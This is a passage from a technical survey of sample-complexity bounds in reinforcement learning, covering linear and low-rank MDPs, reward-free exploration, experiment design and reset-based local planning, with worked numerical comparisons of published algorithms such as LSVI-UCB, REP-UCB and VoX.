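Since Q-functions are linear, the learner can estimate them by regression. The algorithm of Jin and colleagues, LSVI-UCB, begins each episode by planning backwards from the last step. At step h, every past episode k supplies one data point. The input is φ_k, the features of the pair that the learner visited at step h. The target y_k is the reward it received plus V_{h+1} of the state it reached next, where V_{h+1} is the estimate the algorithm has just computed for the following step. The regression is

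Λ_h = I + Σ_k φ_k φ_kᵀ

w_h = Λ_h⁻¹ Σ_k φ_k y_k

and the estimate of the Q-function adds a bonus for uncertainty:

Q_h(s, a) = min{ ⟨φ(s, a), w_h⟩ + β · √(φ(s, a)ᵀ Λ_h⁻¹ φ(s, a)), H }

V_h(s) is the maximum of Q_h(s, a) over actions. After the planning pass, the learner runs the episode and takes the action with the highest Q_h at each step.

The covariance matrix Λ_h replaces the visit counts of a tabular algorithm. Suppose d = 2 and the learner has visited pairs with features (1, 0) 99 times and pairs with features (0, 1) three times. Then Λ_h is diagonal with entries 100 and 4. An untried pair with features (0.6, 0.8) has φᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ = 0.36/100 + 0.64/4 ≈ 0.16, so it gets about the same bonus as if the learner had visited only that pair, five times. In the tabular case, the diagonal entries of Λ_h are the visit counts plus one, and the bonus becomes β/√(visits + 1).

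The regression is sound because the expected target is linear in φ whatever function V_{h+1} is. The noise is harder to handle, because V_{h+1} depends on the same episodes that supply the data points, just as the estimated values did in an estimated table. Jin and colleagues therefore prove that the regression is accurate for every V_{h+1} the algorithm could produce. Each such function is fixed by a vector of d numbers and a matrix of d² numbers, so a fine grid over all of them has about exp(d²) points. Covering them all requires β of order dH, whereas a function chosen in advance would need only √d · H.

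The learner never estimates μ_h itself. With infinitely many states, μ_h has infinitely many unknown entries, and no finite sample could estimate the transition probabilities accurately in total variation.

### How often d dimensions can surprise the learner

With high probability, the bonus keeps Q_h above Q⋆_h everywhere. The learner's policy then loses at most about twice the sum of the bonuses along its trajectory, plus random fluctuation. So the loss is large only when the learner visits a feature direction where its estimates are uncertain, and each such visit reduces that uncertainty. It remains to bound the number of these visits.

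Fix a step h and let u_k = φ_kᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ_k be the squared uncertainty at the pair visited in episode k, just before the data point is added. Adding it changes the determinant of Λ by a known factor:

det(Λ + φ_k φ_kᵀ) = det(Λ) · (1 + u_k)

The determinant starts at 1. After K episodes no eigenvalue of Λ exceeds 1 + K, so the determinant is at most (1 + K)^d. Taking logarithms, and using log(1 + u) ≥ u/2 for u between 0 and 1, gives

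Σ_k u_k ≤ 2d · log(1 + K)

For d = 10 and a million episodes, the right-hand side is about 276, so the uncertainty √u_k can exceed 1/2 in at most about 1,100 of those episodes. This bound does not depend on the number of states.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the uncertainties √u_k add up to at most √(2dK · log(1 + K)). Multiplying by β ≈ dH and adding up the H steps gives a regret of about √(d³H⁴K), and the usual conversion turns this into d³H⁴/ε² episodes. (Jin and colleagues write d³H³/ε² episodes in their remark on PAC guarantees, but that doesn't follow from their own regret bound.)

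*Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) reduced the regret to d√(H³K) for large K. Its regression gives less weight to data points whose next-state value varies a lot, which saves a factor of √H for the same reason that variance-based bounds save one in the tabular case. The remaining gain, a factor of √d, comes from splitting V_{h+1} into V⋆_{h+1}, which is fixed and needs no grid, and the remaining error, which needs the grid but shrinks as the learner improves.

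The split works only if the estimated values never rise from one episode to the next, so the algorithm keeps the minimum of all its past estimates. A minimum over K functions would make the grid far too large. The algorithm therefore updates its estimates only when the determinant of some Λ_h has doubled, which happens about dH · log K times. Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, claimed the same rate earlier with a different way of keeping the estimates monotone. That part of their proof had a gap, which they later fixed by adopting the rare updates.

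Regret of order d√(H³K) cannot be improved. Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári (2020), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes*, proved a matching lower bound for a related model, in which the true dynamics are an unknown mixture of known ones, and He and colleagues apply it to linear MDPs. A lower bound on regret doesn't settle the PAC question, though, because a learner that only has to return a good policy at the end can explore in ways that give up a lot of reward.

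### Exploring before the task is known

*Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies a learner that explores without seeing any rewards. Afterwards, it must be able to return an ε-optimal policy for every linear reward function at once. In a laboratory, one batch of robot trials could then be used for many tasks.

For a given step h, their algorithm rewards the learner for visiting features where the uncertainty φᵀΛ⁻¹φ is still large, and it runs a low-regret algorithm on this artificial reward. It then drops the directions that the data now cover well and runs a longer round on the remaining ones, which are harder to reach. This takes fewer episodes than it otherwise would because the algorithm allows more uncertainty in rarer directions, where errors matter less, as with rare states in a table. If no policy meets a direction in more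 than one episode in a thousand, the learner can tolerate a thousand times the error there and so needs only a millionth of the data. Each data point takes a thousand times longer to collect, so the direction needs a thousandth of the episodes that a common one does.

Once a reward function is given, the learner runs least-squares value iteration on the stored data. The algorithm explores each step separately, so V_{h+1} is independent of the data for step h, which lets β be of order √d · H. For small ε, the algorithm needs about d²H⁵/ε² episodes in total, compared with d³H⁶/ε² and d³H⁵/ε² for earlier reward-free algorithms.

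The same paper proves that the factor of d² is unavoidable even for a learner that knows the reward from the start. The proof centers on a one-step problem whose actions are all the vectors φ of length 1. Action φ gives reward 1 with probability 1/2 + ⟨θ, φ⟩, where every coordinate of θ is either +c or −c. If c is about ε/√d, the learner must get most of the d signs right to come within ε of the best action. One trial gives information of order c² = ε²/d about all the signs together, because an action of length 1 can't be large in every coordinate. Learning d signs therefore takes about d · d/ε² = d²/ε² trials. With H steps, the bound becomes d²H²/ε² episodes. The proof uses infinitely many actions, so it doesn't by itself rule out a smaller sample requirement for a robot with only a few.

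In tabular MDPs, a learner that doesn't know the reward needs more samples. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) gives S²AH³/ε² episodes for handling every reward function, and a tight lower bound. It needs only SAH³/ε² in the reward-agnostic setting, where the learner has to do well on a limited set of reward functions fixed before it explores, so the extra factor of S comes from covering all rewards simultaneously. The paper by Wagenmaker and colleagues is better read as showing that worst-case linear MDPs are already so hard with a known reward that hiding it adds no difficulty than as showing that linear structure removes the need for extra samples, which its title may suggest. With d = SA, d² is S²A², which is more than S²A.

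### Choosing what to sample

With a generative model, the learner can sample any state-action pair, and in a linear MDP it can use the known features to choose which pairs to sample. Suppose 99 of 100 pairs have features (1, 0) and the last has (0, 1). If the learner spreads n draws evenly, the last pair gets n/100 of them and its squared uncertainty is 100/n. If the learner gives half the draws to each feature direction, the largest squared uncertainty falls to 2/n.

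Statisticians call this experiment design. Let ω(s, a) be the share of draws given to the pair (s, a), and let Λ(ω) = Σ ω(s, a) · φ(s, a)φ(s, a)ᵀ. A G-optimal design is the ω that minimizes the largest value of φᵀΛ(ω)⁻¹φ over all pairs. The average of this quantity under ω is d, so its maximum can't be lower than d, and Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved that a G-optimal design attains this bound. After n draws from such a design, the squared uncertainty is at most about d/n for every pair.

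Taupin, Jedra and Proutière (2022), in *Best Policy Identification in Linear MDPs*, build an algorithm, GSS, on this design. The ideal sampling shares for a particular MDP solve an intractable optimization problem that depends on the unknown transitions. The G-optimal design depends only on the features, so the learner can compute it before drawing a single sample. GSS draws pairs in those proportions, estimates θ and μ by least squares, and stops when the estimated MDP indicates that it has enough data. In discounted problems, the expected number of draws is at most about

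d · (d + log(1/δ)) / ((1−γ)⁴ · (ε + Δ)²)

where Δ is the smallest gap, over all states, between the best action's value and any other's. For d = 10, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and Δ = 0 this is on the order of 100 million draws. The tabular method needs that many for 1,000 state-action pairs, so the features start to pay off beyond that size. The gap Δ is less help than it looks. When states vary continuously, there is usually some state where two actions are nearly tied, and then Δ is close to zero.

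Taupin and colleagues also describe two earlier results for generative models. Yang and Wang (2019) assume that the learner has d anchor pairs, and that every other pair's features are a weighted average of the anchors' features. The learner then needs to sample only the anchors, because any other row of the transition table is an average of the anchor rows with the same weights, and averaging doesn't amplify errors. In effect the learner has a table with d rows, and it needs d/((1−γ)³ε²) draws, or about a million in the example. Yang and Wang proved a matching lower bound. The anchor assumption is strong. In the puck example, it would require one push that always makes the puck stick, another that always makes it slide, and a third that always sends it flying.

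Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2020) do not use anchors of this kind. Their learner simulates the current policy from state-action pairs selected by a G-optimal design, fits a linear Q-function to the returns, improves the policy and repeats. Their sample bound grows steeply, as 1/(1−γ)⁸.

### Experiment design when the learner has to travel

To observe a particular feature vector, an online learner must find a policy that reaches it, but it doesn't know the transitions that determine which policies do. Wagenmaker and Jamieson (2022) give an algorithm for this case, PEDEL, in *Instance-Dependent Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Linear MDPs via Online Experiment Design*.

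PEDEL compares whole policies. Let φ_{π,h} be the average feature vector that policy π meets at step h. The value of π is the sum of ⟨φ_{π,h}, θ_h⟩ over the steps, so to evaluate π the learner needs accurate estimates only along the directions φ_{π,h}. The algorithm starts with a long list of policies that must contain a near-optimal one. In each round it halves its tolerance, collects data until it can evaluate every remaining policy to that tolerance, and removes those clearly worse than the best. Later rounds therefore collect no data to improve estimates along directions that only the removed policies use.

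To collect the data, PEDEL finds the listed direction with the greatest uncertainty, defines an artificial reward for visiting features that reduce that uncertainty, and runs a low-regret algorithm with this reward. Repeating these steps with the new data approximates the best design that any mixture of policies could achieve, without computing which designs are achievable.

Up to factors of H, and with V^π for the value of π from the start state, the number of episodes is

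(d + log(1/δ)) · Σ_h min over exploration policies of max over π of φ_{π,h}ᵀ Λ_h⁻¹ φ_{π,h} / max(V⋆ − V^π, ε)²

plus a term that grows only logarithmically in 1/ε. Λ_h is here the average of φφᵀ under the exploration policy. A policy is expensive to rule out if its features are hard to reach or if it is nearly as good as the best. In the worst case the total is about d²H⁶/ε². On one family of two-step problems, though, PEDEL needs only about log(d/δ)/ε² episodes for small ε, while any algorithm with low regret needs at least d · log(1/δ)/ε². That includes LSVI-UCB and other optimistic methods.

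The extra term can be large because it is polynomial in 1/λ, where λ measures how well the learner can cover the feature space. At each step h, some exploration policy makes the smallest eigenvalue of Λ_h as large as possible, and λ is the lowest of these maximized eigenvalues over all steps. PEDEL's guarantee requires λ to be positive, which means that at every step some policy must produce variation in every feature direction. In a table, the smallest eigenvalue is the probability of visiting the least-visited pair. The puck task with one coordinate per pair has λ = 0, because the puck is always at Start at step 1. Dropping the directions that no policy can reach would make λ positive, but a direction that comes up once in a thousand episodes would still keep it below 0.001. The reward-free algorithm does not need λ to be positive, because it tolerates more error where visits are rare.

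PEDEL is also impractical to run as written, because it loops over every policy in a list whose length is exponential in dH.

### The bounds side by side

The table gives numbers of episodes, assuming that the reward at each step is at most 1 and that transitions may change from step to step. It omits constants, logarithms and the dependence on δ. The last column shows both terms evaluated at d = H = 10 and ε = 0.1, a tolerance of 1% of the maximum total reward.

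| Result | Main term | Further term | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSVI-UCB (Jin and colleagues), from regret | d³H⁴/ε² | none | 1 billion |
| LSVI-UCB++ (He and colleagues), from regret | d²H³/ε² | d⁷H⁸/ε | 10 million + 10 quadrillion |
| Reward-free exploration (Wagenmaker and colleagues) | d²H⁵/ε² | d^4.5 H⁶/ε | 1 billion + 300 billion |
| PEDEL (Wagenmaker and Jamieson), worst case | d²H⁶/ε² | polynomial in d, H and 1/λ | 10 billion + further term |
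| Lower bound (Wagenmaker and colleagues) | d²H²/ε² | none | 1 million |

In their main terms, the best upper bound and the lower bound have the same power of d and are within a factor of H of each other. Wagenmaker and colleagues conjecture that the power of H in their lower bound can be increased.

Because of the further terms, the proof for LSVI-UCB++ gives a better guarantee than the one for plain LSVI-UCB only when ε is below about 10⁻⁸ in this example. At any tolerance an engineer would care about, the oldest algorithm in the table has the best guarantee. These terms may well come from the proofs rather than the algorithms, since the similar term for UCB-VI turned out to be avoidable. Until someone removes them, "nearly optimal" applies only when ε is too small to be useful in practice.

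Linear bounds aren't always smaller than tabular ones. Treating a table with 400 state-action pairs as a linear MDP with d = 400 makes the main term d²H³/ε² 400 times larger than the tabular SAH³/ε². On main terms alone, features reduce the number of samples only if d is below √(SA), which is 20 here. However, when d is fixed, the linear bound doesn't grow with the number of states or actions. The independence from A is a benefit of knowing the features. Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Sample Complexity for Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning Under Low-Rank MDPs*, prove that a learner that must find the features itself needs a number of episodes that grows with the number of actions.

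### When the features fit only approximately

Nobody's features are exactly right. Jin and colleagues analyse an MDP whose transition probabilities are within total-variation distance ζ of a linear model at every pair, and whose rewards are within ζ of linear ones. Each Q-function is then within 2Hζ of a linear function. LSVI-UCB still works, with a larger bonus that depends on ζ and grows from episode to episode, but the policy it returns can fall short of the optimum by

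ε + ζdH², up to constants and logarithms.

More data reduces ε but not the second part, which is 1,000ζ for d = H = 10. Keeping that part to 0.1 requires features that predict every transition to within 0.0001. At ζ = 0.01 it reaches 10, the maximum total reward, and the guarantee is empty because no policy can lose more than that. The bound covers the worst case over all MDPs and all the ways the features could be wrong, so it gives little information about the loss from an ordinary misfit.

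A well-chosen design limits how much the regression itself amplifies such errors. Suppose a Q-function is within ξ of linear at every pair, and the learner fits it to data from a G-optimal design. The misfit at the sampled pairs shifts the prediction at any other pair by at most

ξ · Σ ω(s′, a′) · |φ(s, a)ᵀ Λ(ω)⁻¹ φ(s′, a′)| ≤ ξ · √(φ(s, a)ᵀ Λ(ω)⁻¹ φ(s, a)) ≤ ξ√d

where the first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz and the second is the defining property of the design. With 100 features, an error of 0.01 in the fit can become an error of about 0.1 at a pair the learner never sampled. The approach of Lattimore and colleagues keeps each regression within this limit, although repeated policy improvement can still multiply the error by something on the order of 1/(1−γ)². A badly spread sample has no such protection: if the data barely cover some direction, a small misfit elsewhere can tilt the fitted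 function along it by far more than √d.

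## How many samples are needed when the features of a low-rank MDP must be learned?

When a robot's states are camera images, nobody can write down a feature vector for every state and action in advance. The usual model is then the low-rank MDP. Its transition probabilities are inner products of a feature vector φ(s, a) and a vector μ(s′), as in a linear MDP, but the learner knows neither φ nor μ. If it knew φ, it could run LSVI-UCB. As Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues point out in *FLAMBE* (2020), a learner without φ needs varied data to learn good features, but it may need good features to explore well enough to collect that data.

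### A list of candidate features

Without further assumptions, the number of samples needed to learn a low-rank MDP can grow with the number of states. Agarwal and colleagues show this with a two-step problem. Each episode starts at one of M images, chosen at random. The learner has two actions, one leading to a good state and the other to a bad state, and the right action varies arbitrarily from image to image. The rank is 2 because there are only two possible next states, but knowing the right action for one image gives no information about the others. A learner that has run at most M/2 episodes returns, with probability at least 1/8, a policy whose value is at least 1/8 below the optimum.

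Low rank still helps when the states fit in a table. In *Spectral Entry-wise Matrix Estimation for Low-Rank Reinforcement Learning*, Stojanovic, Jedra and Proutiere (2023) count the observed transitions between n states and replace the table of counts with the closest table of low rank, which removes much of the noise. The learner can then find a near-optimal policy for any reward function after about nA/ε² samples, compared with n²A/ε² for a table without this structure. The number of samples still grows with n, and the result assumes that all transitions are about equally frequent, which makes exploration easy.

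To get rid of n, the algorithms below assume that the learner has a finite class Φ of candidate feature maps, one of which is correct. In practice, Φ might contain every setting of a neural network's weights. One simple approach is to join all the candidates into one long feature vector and run LSVI-UCB on it. Modi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Model-free Representation Learning and Exploration in Low-rank MDPs*, point out that the number of samples then grows polynomially with the size of Φ, which is far too many for a network. The goal is a bound that grows only with log|Φ|. For a network with 1,000 weights of 32 bits each, Φ has 2³²⁰⁰⁰ members and its natural logarithm is about 22,000, which is manageable but not small.

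Earlier impossibility results, which Modi and colleagues cite, rule out bounds that are logarithmic in both the length of the joined vector and the number of actions A. The bounds below therefore grow polynomially with A.

### Photographs of a puck

The simplest example is a block MDP, in which each observation reveals one of a few hidden states. Suppose the puck robot sees photographs of the puck at Start, Short, Target or Off, but the lighting varies and it never sees the same photograph twice. Each possible photograph is a state, so there are infinitely many states, but only the puck's position matters.

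For any photograph of the puck at Start, the feature vector for a tap is (0.2, 0.8, 0, 0), the probabilities that the puck will next be at Start, Short, Target or Off. The vector μ(s′) gives the probability of the photograph s′ for each of these four positions, so d = 4. A candidate feature map in Φ is effectively a rule for sorting photographs by position, plus a table of next-position probabilities. With the right sorting rule, the robot would again have a tabular problem with four states. To learn the rule, it needs photographs of the puck at Short, and it has to tap the puck to get them.

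In a general low-rank MDP, unlike in a block MDP, two hidden outcomes may produce the same observation, as long as the observation still determines the probabilities of what happens next. Agarwal and colleagues construct MDPs of rank 2 with M observations that no block MDP with fewer than M hidden states can describe. Features can also have negative coordinates, in which case they are not probabilities of hidden outcomes. Describing some MDPs of rank about n² in terms of hidden outcomes requires a number of outcomes exponential in n. A sample bound that depends on the number of hidden outcomes can therefore be exponentially larger than one that depends on the rank.

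### Fitting a model and exploring where it is uncertain

*Representation Learning for Online and Offline RL in Low-rank MDPs* (Uehara, Zhang and Sun, 2021) resolves the circular problem with REP-UCB, an algorithm that alternates between learning features and exploring. REP-UCB also requires a class of candidates for μ, so that each pair (φ, μ) is a complete model of the environment. Let N be the number of such models. Each round has four steps.

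1. Explore: run the current policy, stop at a random time, take two random actions and store the two resulting transitions.
2. Fit: choose the model (φ̂, μ̂) that makes all the stored transitions most likely, which means maximizing the sum of log⟨φ(s, a), μ(s′)⟩.
3. Add a bonus: compute the covariance matrix Σ̂ with the newly fitted features φ̂, and give each state-action pair a bonus proportional to √(φ̂ᵀΣ̂⁻¹φ̂), up to a maximum of 2.
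4. Plan: find the policy that is optimal in the fitted model when the reward includes the bonus. This takes no real samples, and the result is the exploration policy for the next round.

At the end, the learner returns a policy picked at random from all the rounds.

This algorithm resembles LSVI-UCB with fitted features in place of known ones, but the bonus no longer bounds the error at every state-action pair, as it does when the features are known. Fitted features can match the data well on average and still be badly wrong at a particular state-action pair. After n rounds, maximum likelihood guarantees only that the model's squared total-variation error, averaged over the collected data, is about log(N)/n.

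Uehara and colleagues use this guarantee by relating the bonus at one step to the model's error at the next. In the fitted model, the average of any function of the next state, including the model's own error, is linear in φ̂(s, a). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expected error at the next step is therefore at most √(φ̂ᵀΣ̂⁻¹φ̂) times a factor that depends only on average errors over the data. Because the random actions try each action with probability 1/A, the average error under any other choice of actions is at most A times larger. With bonuses, the fitted model therefore overestimates the value of every policy from the start state, or underestimates it by at most an amount that shrinks like √(A · log(N)/n). It may underestimate the value from other states.

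There is a second complication. The determinant argument for linear MDPs counts how often the learner can meet an uncertain direction, but it requires features that stay the same, and here they change every round. Uehara and colleagues do the counting with the true φ, which appears only in the proof. The result, when the total reward is at most 1, is about

d⁴A² · log(N) / ((1−γ)⁵ε²) episodes.

The earlier algorithm FLAMBE fits its models in the same way but explores without a reward, working forward through the episode one step at a time. It returns a model whose average total-variation error is at most ε at every step under any policy, so the learner can reuse it for any reward function. Its bound is d⁷A⁹H²²/ε¹⁰ episodes, times the logarithm of the class size. With d = A = H = 10 and ε = 0.1, the first factor is 10⁴⁸, so the result is useful mainly as a proof that a polynomial number of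 episodes is enough.

Cheng and colleagues' algorithm, RAFFLE, learns the same kind of model from far fewer episodes. FLAMBE collects a large batch of data with each exploration policy, whereas RAFFLE refits after collecting one episode per step of the horizon. It stops when no policy could collect much total bonus in the fitted model, because the model's error is then small under every policy.

### Learning features without modelling the images

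A candidate for μ has to give the probability of every possible photograph, including the shadows and the background. Model-free algorithms don't need candidates for μ, only the class Φ. Modi and colleagues developed the feature-learning step that these algorithms use. As in a linear MDP, the expected value of any function v of the next state is linear in the true φ. The algorithms therefore search Φ for a candidate that has this property for a large set of test functions v, which they build from Φ.

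For a given φ and v, the natural measure of fit is the squared loss, the average of (⟨φ(s, a), w⟩ − v(s′))² over the data, with the best choice of w. The trouble is that this loss includes the randomness of the next state. Let v be 1 if the puck is on Target and 0 otherwise. After a shove from Start, v is a coin flip, so the expected loss is at least 0.25 however good the features are. A search for the test function with the highest loss would simply pick noisy ones. The remedy is to subtract the lowest loss that any candidate in Φ achieves on the same v:

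min over φ of max over v of [ min over w of loss(φ, w, v) − min over φ̃, w̃ of loss(φ̃, w̃, v) ]

Because the true features are among the candidates, the subtracted term removes the noise and leaves only the error due to φ. This nested problem is hard to solve directly, so a more practical version fits φ to a short list of test functions, searches for a test function that φ predicts badly, adds it to the list and repeats. For test functions between 0 and 1, this procedure ends after at most about 52d²/τ rounds, where τ is the tolerance.

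MOFFLE, the full algorithm of Modi and colleagues, relies on a reachability condition, which requires that for every hidden outcome at every step, some policy produces it with probability at least η. The number of episodes then includes a term proportional to 1/η⁵. If no policy produces the rarest outcome with probability above one in a thousand, 1/η⁵ is at least 10¹⁵.

Mhammedi, Block and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Model-Free Exploration in Low-Rank MDPs*, keep this way of learning features but change how the learner explores. Let w_π be the average feature vector that policy π meets at step h. Their algorithm, VoX, looks for d policies π₁, …, π_d whose vectors span all the others with small coefficients:

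w_π = Σ_i β_i · w_{π_i}, with every β_i between −C and C.

Mathematicians call such a set a barycentric spanner. To see why it helps, take any state x at step h+1. The probability that π reaches x is

⟨w_π, μ(x)⟩ = Σ_i β_i · ⟨w_{π_i}, μ(x)⟩ ≤ C · Σ_i (probability that π_i reaches x).

So if any policy reaches x with probability p, some policy among the d reaches it with probability at least p/(Cd). With d = 10 and C = 2, this is p/20, regardless of how many states there are. Allowing for estimation errors halves this guarantee and excludes states too rare to affect the final policy much.

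To find these policies, VoX starts with any d vectors and replaces one with a new policy's vector whenever this would at least double the volume they span, which is the absolute value of a determinant. By Cramer's rule, the absolute value of each coefficient β_i is the ratio of the volumes after and before a swap, so when no swap can double the volume, all coefficients are at most 2 in absolute value. The determinant is linear in the vector being swapped, so finding the best swap is itself a reinforcement learning problem, with a reward that is linear in the features. VoX solves on the order of d · log d such problems, up to a further logarithm in the accuracy.

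VoX goes through the steps of the episode in order. It uses its policies for step h to collect data, learns features from the data, and finds d spanning policies. It then adds a random action to each spanning policy to get its exploration policies for step h+2. The first published version still relied on reachability. Mhammedi and colleagues later removed this condition by spanning a slightly different set of vectors, for which all the artificial rewards are non-negative.

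### The bounds and the computation behind them

These results treat some computations as oracles, subroutines that solve a hard optimization problem and count as a single step. The choice of oracle affects the number of samples needed. OLIVE, which Jiang, Krishnamurthy and others published in 2017, has one of the lowest sample bounds, but it searches through all candidate value functions and is computationally inefficient even for small tabular MDPs.

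*Breaking the Computational Barrier* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest result for the standard problem, with an algorithm called Opt-AC. Like REP-UCB, Opt-AC fits a model by maximum likelihood and adds a bonus. It then builds a policy backwards from the last step. At each step, it uses regression to estimate how good each action is, given the actions already chosen for later steps, and picks the one with the highest estimate.

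The table assumes rewards of at most 1 per step and omits constants, dependence on δ and most logarithms. Υ is the class of candidates for μ. The FLAMBE and VoX rows use the definitions of accuracy from their original papers, so they are only roughly comparable with the rest. The last column uses d = A = H = 10, ε = 0.1 and, for MOFFLE, η = 0.1, and omits the factor for the class size.

| Algorithm | Episodes | Factor for class size | Oracles and conditions | Example |
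|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLIVE | d³AH⁵/ε² | log∣Φ∣ | search through all value functions | 10¹¹ |
| FLAMBE, Agarwal and colleagues | d⁷A⁹H²²/ε¹⁰ | log(∣Φ∣∣Υ∣) | maximum likelihood; sampling from the fitted model | 10⁴⁸ |
| REP-UCB, Uehara and colleagues | d⁴A²H⁷/ε² | log(∣Φ∣∣Υ∣) | maximum likelihood; planning in the fitted model | 10¹⁵ |
| RAFFLE, Cheng and colleagues | d²A(d² + A)H⁵/ε² | log²(∣Φ∣∣Υ∣) | the same as REP-UCB | 10¹² |
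| Opt-AC, Huang and colleagues | d³A²H⁵/ε² | log(∣Φ∣∣Υ∣) | maximum likelihood; regression; a sampler that covers the relevant states | 10¹² |
| MOFFLE, Modi and colleagues | d¹¹A¹⁴H⁶/η⁵ + d³A⁵H⁷/(ε²η) | log∣Φ∣, plus the log of the number of reward functions in the second term | the nested min-max-min problem; reachability η | 10³⁶ |
| VoX, Mhammedi and colleagues | d¹³A²H⁶/ε² | d + log∣Φ∣ | minimax feature learning | 10²³ |
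| Lower bound, Cheng and colleagues | HdA/ε² | none | holds for any algorithm | 10⁵ |

With known features, LSVI-UCB has a bound of d³H⁴/ε² episodes. Opt-AC's bound is larger by a factor of A²H times the logarithm of the class size. Here A²H is 1,000, and the logarithm is at least 22,000 for the small network from before.

RAFFLE's bound in the table is (d² + A)/(dA) times that of Huang and colleagues. For d = 10, this ratio is 2.6 with four actions and 1.1 with ten, but with 1,000 actions RAFFLE's bound is about nine times smaller. Huang and colleagues report an improvement by a factor of d, which holds only if RAFFLE's bound is rounded up to d⁴A²H⁵/ε². Their bound improves more clearly in its dependence on the class size, because RAFFLE's full bound contains the square of the logarithm of the class size.

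The main advance is in computation. Huang and colleagues measure each oracle by how many regression problems are needed to replace it and how accurately they must be solved. Evaluating a given policy takes one regression of ordinary accuracy. The best reduction they know for finding the best policy in a fitted model requires the regression error to shrink at least as fast as A^(−2H), which is about 10⁻¹² with four actions and ten steps. This doesn't prove that planning requires such accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues had already shown how to plan in polynomial time by running an algorithm for linear MDPs inside the fitted model, if an oracle can sample from that model.

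Opt-AC requires that the learner can sample states from a distribution that covers wherever the optimal policy would go in the fitted models. Poor coverage increases the computation needed but not the number of real episodes. Huang and colleagues call the assumption mild because a uniform distribution is enough when the state space is compact. That seems reasonable for a robot's joint angles but not for photographs, because nearly all random arrays of pixels are noise. They also cite 2025 work by Rohatgi and Foster, who found fundamental obstacles to reducing the problem to regression even in block MDPs.

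Learners may also have to respect constraints, such as a limit on collisions. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives the first guarantee for constrained learning with unknown features. The algorithm's regret and total constraint violation both grow as K^(3/4) over K rounds, which corresponds to on the order of 1/ε⁴ episodes. The theorem doesn't cover the version used in the experiments, which replaces the minimax feature search with a simpler method in which a network learns to predict the next state.

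### Do unknown features cost strictly more?

Cheng and colleagues prove the lower bound of HdA/ε² with a set of needle-in-a-haystack problems. The learner chooses how long to wait in a starting state, then walks down a binary tree to one of about d/2 leaves and takes one of A actions there. Every action leads to a good or a bad state with probability 1/2 each, except that one combination of step, leaf and action leads to the good state with probability 1/2 + 2ε. There are on the order of HdA combinations, and ruling one out takes about 1/ε² tries. They present this as a result for reward-free exploration, but the reward is the same in all these problems, so the bound also holds for a learner that knows the reward.

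From this they conclude that finding a near-optimal policy is strictly harder in low-rank MDPs than in linear ones, because their lower bound grows with A, while a known upper bound for linear MDPs, d³H⁴/ε², does not. But HdA is larger than d³H⁴ only if A exceeds about d²H³, which is 100,000 actions for d = H = 10. With fewer actions, the lower bound for unknown features is below the upper bound for known ones, so the comparison doesn't show that unknown features make the problem harder. A later bound for linear MDPs, with main term d²H³/ε², reduces the threshold to dH², or 1,000 actions, but only for extremely small ε, where that term dominates. For a robot with ten possible pushes, these bounds leave open whether unknown features make the worst case harder.

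The construction gives better evidence that knowing the features is valuable. All the ordinary combinations have the same feature vector at the leaves, with two entries of 1/2, while the special one has entries 1/2 + 2ε and 1/2 − 2ε. A learner that knew φ could identify the special combination before its first episode, so knowing the features saves essentially all of the HdA/ε² episodes on these problems. This is consistent with the weaker worst-case comparison, because other linear MDPs are hard even when the learner knows φ.

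The number of episodes needed when the features are unknown is also far from settled. In the example, the lower bound is 100,000 and the best upper bounds are in the hundreds of billions, before accounting for the size of the class. Liu and colleagues note that nobody has found a matching lower bound.

### Polynomial, with conditions

All the guarantees assume that the transition probabilities have exactly low rank and that the class of candidate features contains the right ones. Huang and colleagues argue that many real systems are approximately low-rank, because d features, with d on the order of 1/ζ², can approximate smooth dynamics to within ζ. At ζ = 0.01, d is about 10,000 and d³ is about 10¹². However, their sample bound doesn't yet cover approximately low-rank MDPs. A practical variant had mixed results in their tests on six simulated control tasks. Adding the exploration bonus to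 the new features raised the average score on the HalfCheetah task from 6,152 to 6,454 but lowered it on the Ant task from 2,701 to 1,910, with only four runs each.

Even so, a polynomial bound can be far smaller than an exponential one. With 4 actions and 100 steps, A^H is about 10⁶⁰, while d³A²H⁵ is about 10¹⁴ for d = 10. The overview *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that polynomial-time algorithms achieve this kind of result, which is true if each call to an oracle counts as one computational step.

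None of these algorithms uses a simulator of the environment or resets it to a chosen state. When FLAMBE samples from a model, it uses one it has fitted to real episodes. So with strong enough oracles, polynomially many real episodes are enough for any low-rank MDP whose features are in the class. A simulator can still reduce that number, but it can reduce an exponential number of real episodes to a polynomial one only for a learner limited to weaker methods, such as simple regression on data from random exploration.

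## What is gained when the simulator can be reset to any state?

Game emulators and physics programs can save their state and reload it later, so they can serve as local simulators. Researchers call learning with such access "local planning". Resets save few samples in tabular problems, because online learners already nearly match learners with a generative model. Resets can help far more when there are too many states to list and the learner may never meet the same one twice. A full generative model is hard to provide in such problems. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (Yin, Thiagarajan and colleagues, 2023) points out that the learner would have to know which positions and velocities of a robot arm are physically possible, or which images are valid frames of a game. Local planning doesn't require this knowledge, because a saved state is always valid.

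### Less travel and repeated draws

The most obvious gain is that the learner can return to a state without having to reach it again from the start. Suppose every step of a task ends the episode with probability 3/4, whatever the learner does. A learner that always restarts from the beginning needs 4²⁰ episodes on average, or about a trillion, to survive 20 steps. A learner that saves each new state and resets to it needs about four tries per step, or 80 in all.

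The other saving comes from drawing several next states from the same starting point. Randomness in the next state inflates the squared loss when a learner checks a candidate Q-function, just as it does when the learner searches for features. With one push left, even the correct value of 0.5 for a shove from Start has a squared error of 0.25, however many photographs of the puck the learner averages over. With resets, the learner can shove repeatedly from one state, average the outcomes, and compare that average with the candidate's value. After 100 shoves, the expected squared error falls to 0.0025.

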